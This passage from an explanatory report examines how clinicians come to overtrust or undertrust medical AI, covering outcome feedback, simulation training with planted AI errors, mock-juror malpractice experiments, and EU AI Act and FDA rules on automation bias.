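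A briefing on where the AI fails might take five minutes at the start of a shift. Most of the work is finding those failures, and the hospital has to repeat that work whenever the developer updates the software. Staff also need to hear where the AI is better than they are, because otherwise the briefing will only warn them about it.

Feedback would let staff discover the AI's strengths and weaknesses, but a small amount can increase overtrust and undertrust at the same time. If everyone in a large department starts using an AI that is right 85% of the time and learns the outcomes of their first ten cases, about 20% will see no errors and about 18% will see three or more, by chance alone. The first group will tend to overtrust the AI and the second to undertrust it, although both have learned from real outcomes. Algorithm aversion may then deepen the second group's undertrust.

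Outcome feedback may also change trust without improving decisions much. *Impact of Model Interpretability and Outcome Feedback on Trust in AI* (Ahn, Almaatouq and colleagues, 2024) reports experiments with 1,511 people in which outcome feedback affected trust in an AI more reliably than explanations did. Neither had more than a modest effect on people's performance.

A hospital can't give its staff the quick feedback that helped the quiz teams, but it can pool everyone's cases and report the AI's results by type of case. For example, a report might show that the AI was wrong in 14 of 60 disagreements on chest scans of children. This is more useful than one doctor's ten cases because it is less subject to luck and staff can see which cases it applies to. Staff can read the report in a minute, but someone has to establish the correct answers first.

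### Practising with planted errors

Real errors by a good AI are rare, so a team may go for months without seeing one. Shaikh and Eppich propose using simulations, in which trainers can plant an AI error, watch whether anyone notices, and discuss it afterwards without harming a patient. In the discussion, trainers would ask each person how they responded to the wrong advice. Teams would also practise asking an AI for information, because it may have a crucial fact that nobody thinks to ask for.

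Training scenarios in which the AI is always wrong could do harm, because trainees may learn to reject whatever it recommends. Some scenarios should therefore include surprising advice that turns out to be right, and trainers should score whether trainees accept correct advice and reject wrong advice. Trainers should also tell staff how often the real system fails, or staff may leave thinking that it is wrong half the time.

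Trainers lack a good way to score these sessions. Hospitals have well-tested checklists for teamwork in anaesthesia, surgery and emergencies, but Shaikh and Eppich point out that these were designed for all-human teams. The checklists don't record whether someone was right to override an AI.

No one knows yet whether simulation training works on the ward. In October 2026, Shaikh and Eppich said that studies following trainees from simulation into practice with real AI systems were urgently needed. A team that catches planted errors in a training room may well be expecting them, so its success doesn't show that it would catch errors on the ward. Simulation also takes more staff time than the other measures, because the whole team has to leave the ward together.

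### How a jury sees it

Staff will find it hard to follow their training if they think doing so will get them sued. *Doctors who disagree with AI could face legal jeopardy* (Bettelheim, November 2026) reported that doctors who overrule an AI may be more likely to lose a malpractice case, based on an experiment published in *NEJM AI* in June 2025.

Brown University's *Use of AI complicates legal liabilities for radiologists, study finds* (2025) describes a study in which more than 1,300 members of the public acted as jurors in invented cases, including one about a radiologist who had missed bleeding in a patient's brain. The researchers varied what the jurors heard about AI.

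| What jurors heard about the missed brain bleed | Sided with the patient |
|---|---|
| Nothing about AI | 56% |
| The AI missed it too | 50% |
| The AI found it and the radiologist disagreed | 73% |
| The AI missed it too, and jurors learned how often it misses things | About 33% |

In a second case, about a missed lung cancer, 79% sided with the patient when the AI had found the tumour.

These verdicts give a radiologist a reason to act on every flag, right or wrong. If she wrongly dismisses a flag, she has a 73% chance of losing in court, by these figures. If she orders another scan and finds nothing, the patient has lost some time and peace of mind but is unlikely to sue. Michael Bernstein, who led the research, worries that radiologists will order unnecessary scans for this reason. More right flags would lead to treatment, but more wrong flags would also lead to tests, so this kind of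 liability would not calibrate trust.

The same figures could also lead doctors to avoid AI. A radiologist who misses a bleed is better off having used no AI (56%) than having used one that found it (73%). Fear of blame can also make doctors ignore unusual advice. If a doctor follows an AI's recommendation for a treatment outside normal practice and it harms the patient, she has to explain why she departed from the standard. Bettelheim cites Johns Hopkins researchers who noted that people consistently hold physicians more liable than the companies that sell the AI or the hospitals that adopt it.

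Jurors do not seem to punish every doctor who follows a wrong AI. When the AI had also missed the bleed, they were slightly more lenient than when there was no AI, though that difference may be chance. The experiment did not test how jurors judge a doctor who gives a harmful treatment because an AI recommended it. The jurors also read only a short scenario, and experts told Bettelheim that few legal precedents exist, so how real courts will treat either mistake is uncertain.

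A follow-up experiment suggests that recording a first judgement could protect doctors as well as patients. Penn State's *How AI is integrated into clinical workflow lowers medical liability perception* reports that 282 mock jurors read about the same brain bleed, which the AI had again found. Nearly 75% thought the radiologist had failed in her duty of care if she read the scan only once, after the AI flagged it, compared with 53% if she read it both before and after the flag. (The university calls this a difference of almost 50%, but its percentages imply about 40%.) The 53% is close to the 56% who sided against a radiologist with no AI, so the extra reading may remove most of the penalty for disagreeing with the AI, though it takes a radiologist's time on every scan.

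Jurors were more forgiving when they knew the AI's error rates. A hospital that measures these rates for its staff briefings could also present them in court, which may make it legally safer for a doctor to overrule the AI with good reason.

The American Medical Association wants to change who pays for harm caused by clinical AI. Its framework, described in *AMA lays out who should be liable when clinical AI harms patients* (Bruce, 2026), divides responsibility among physicians, developers and health systems, and targets indemnification clauses in vendors' contracts. According to Bettelheim, the association also wants laws that shield clinicians when AI products harm patients, and that require AI companies to carry insurance and disclose their products' limitations and performance.

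Disclosure would help with both overtrust and undertrust. A liability shield is riskier, because if it covered anyone who followed an AI's recommendation, agreeing would be the safest choice in every case. A shield for doctors who checked the AI's advice and reasonably chose to follow or reject it would remove some of the pressure to agree.

### What regulators require

The European Union's AI Act names automation bias, the tendency to over-rely on an AI system. Article 14 requires providers of high-risk systems to design them so that the people overseeing a system can understand its limits, stay aware of this bias, and disregard or override the system's output. The article has no equivalent wording about rejecting good advice. Awareness alone is also a weak remedy, so a hospital could comply with this part of the law and see little change in how its staff respond to the AI.

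These duties do not apply yet. The National Law Review reported in July 2026, in "EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force", that an amendment had postponed the duties for high-risk systems. The new date is 2 December 2027 for uses that the Act lists by name, including emergency triage of patients, and 2 August 2028 for AI in products that already have their own safety laws, such as medical devices.

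In the United States, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) considers automation bias when deciding which software to regulate as a medical device. A 2016 law exempts some decision-support software if clinicians can independently review the basis for its recommendations and need not rely mainly on the software. In September 2022 guidance, the FDA considered automation bias a greater danger when software gives one specific answer instead of several options, and when clinicians must act too quickly to weigh other information. In a January 2026 revision, the agency relaxed its approach to software that gives a single recommendation when only one is clinically appropriate. The guidance is not binding.

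The American exemption assumes that clinicians who can review the reasons for a recommendation will use them to catch its errors. The eye-tracking results from the simulated ward and the radiologists' tolerance of faulty reasoning in Spitzer's experiment cast doubt on this. Spitzer's results also fit poorly with the FDA's concern about single answers, because participants accepted wrong advice far more often when it came as a list of five diagnoses than as a single diagnosis. Neither regulator requires developers to measure how often clinicians accept a system's right advice and reject its wrong advice, a measurement that would test the assumption directly.
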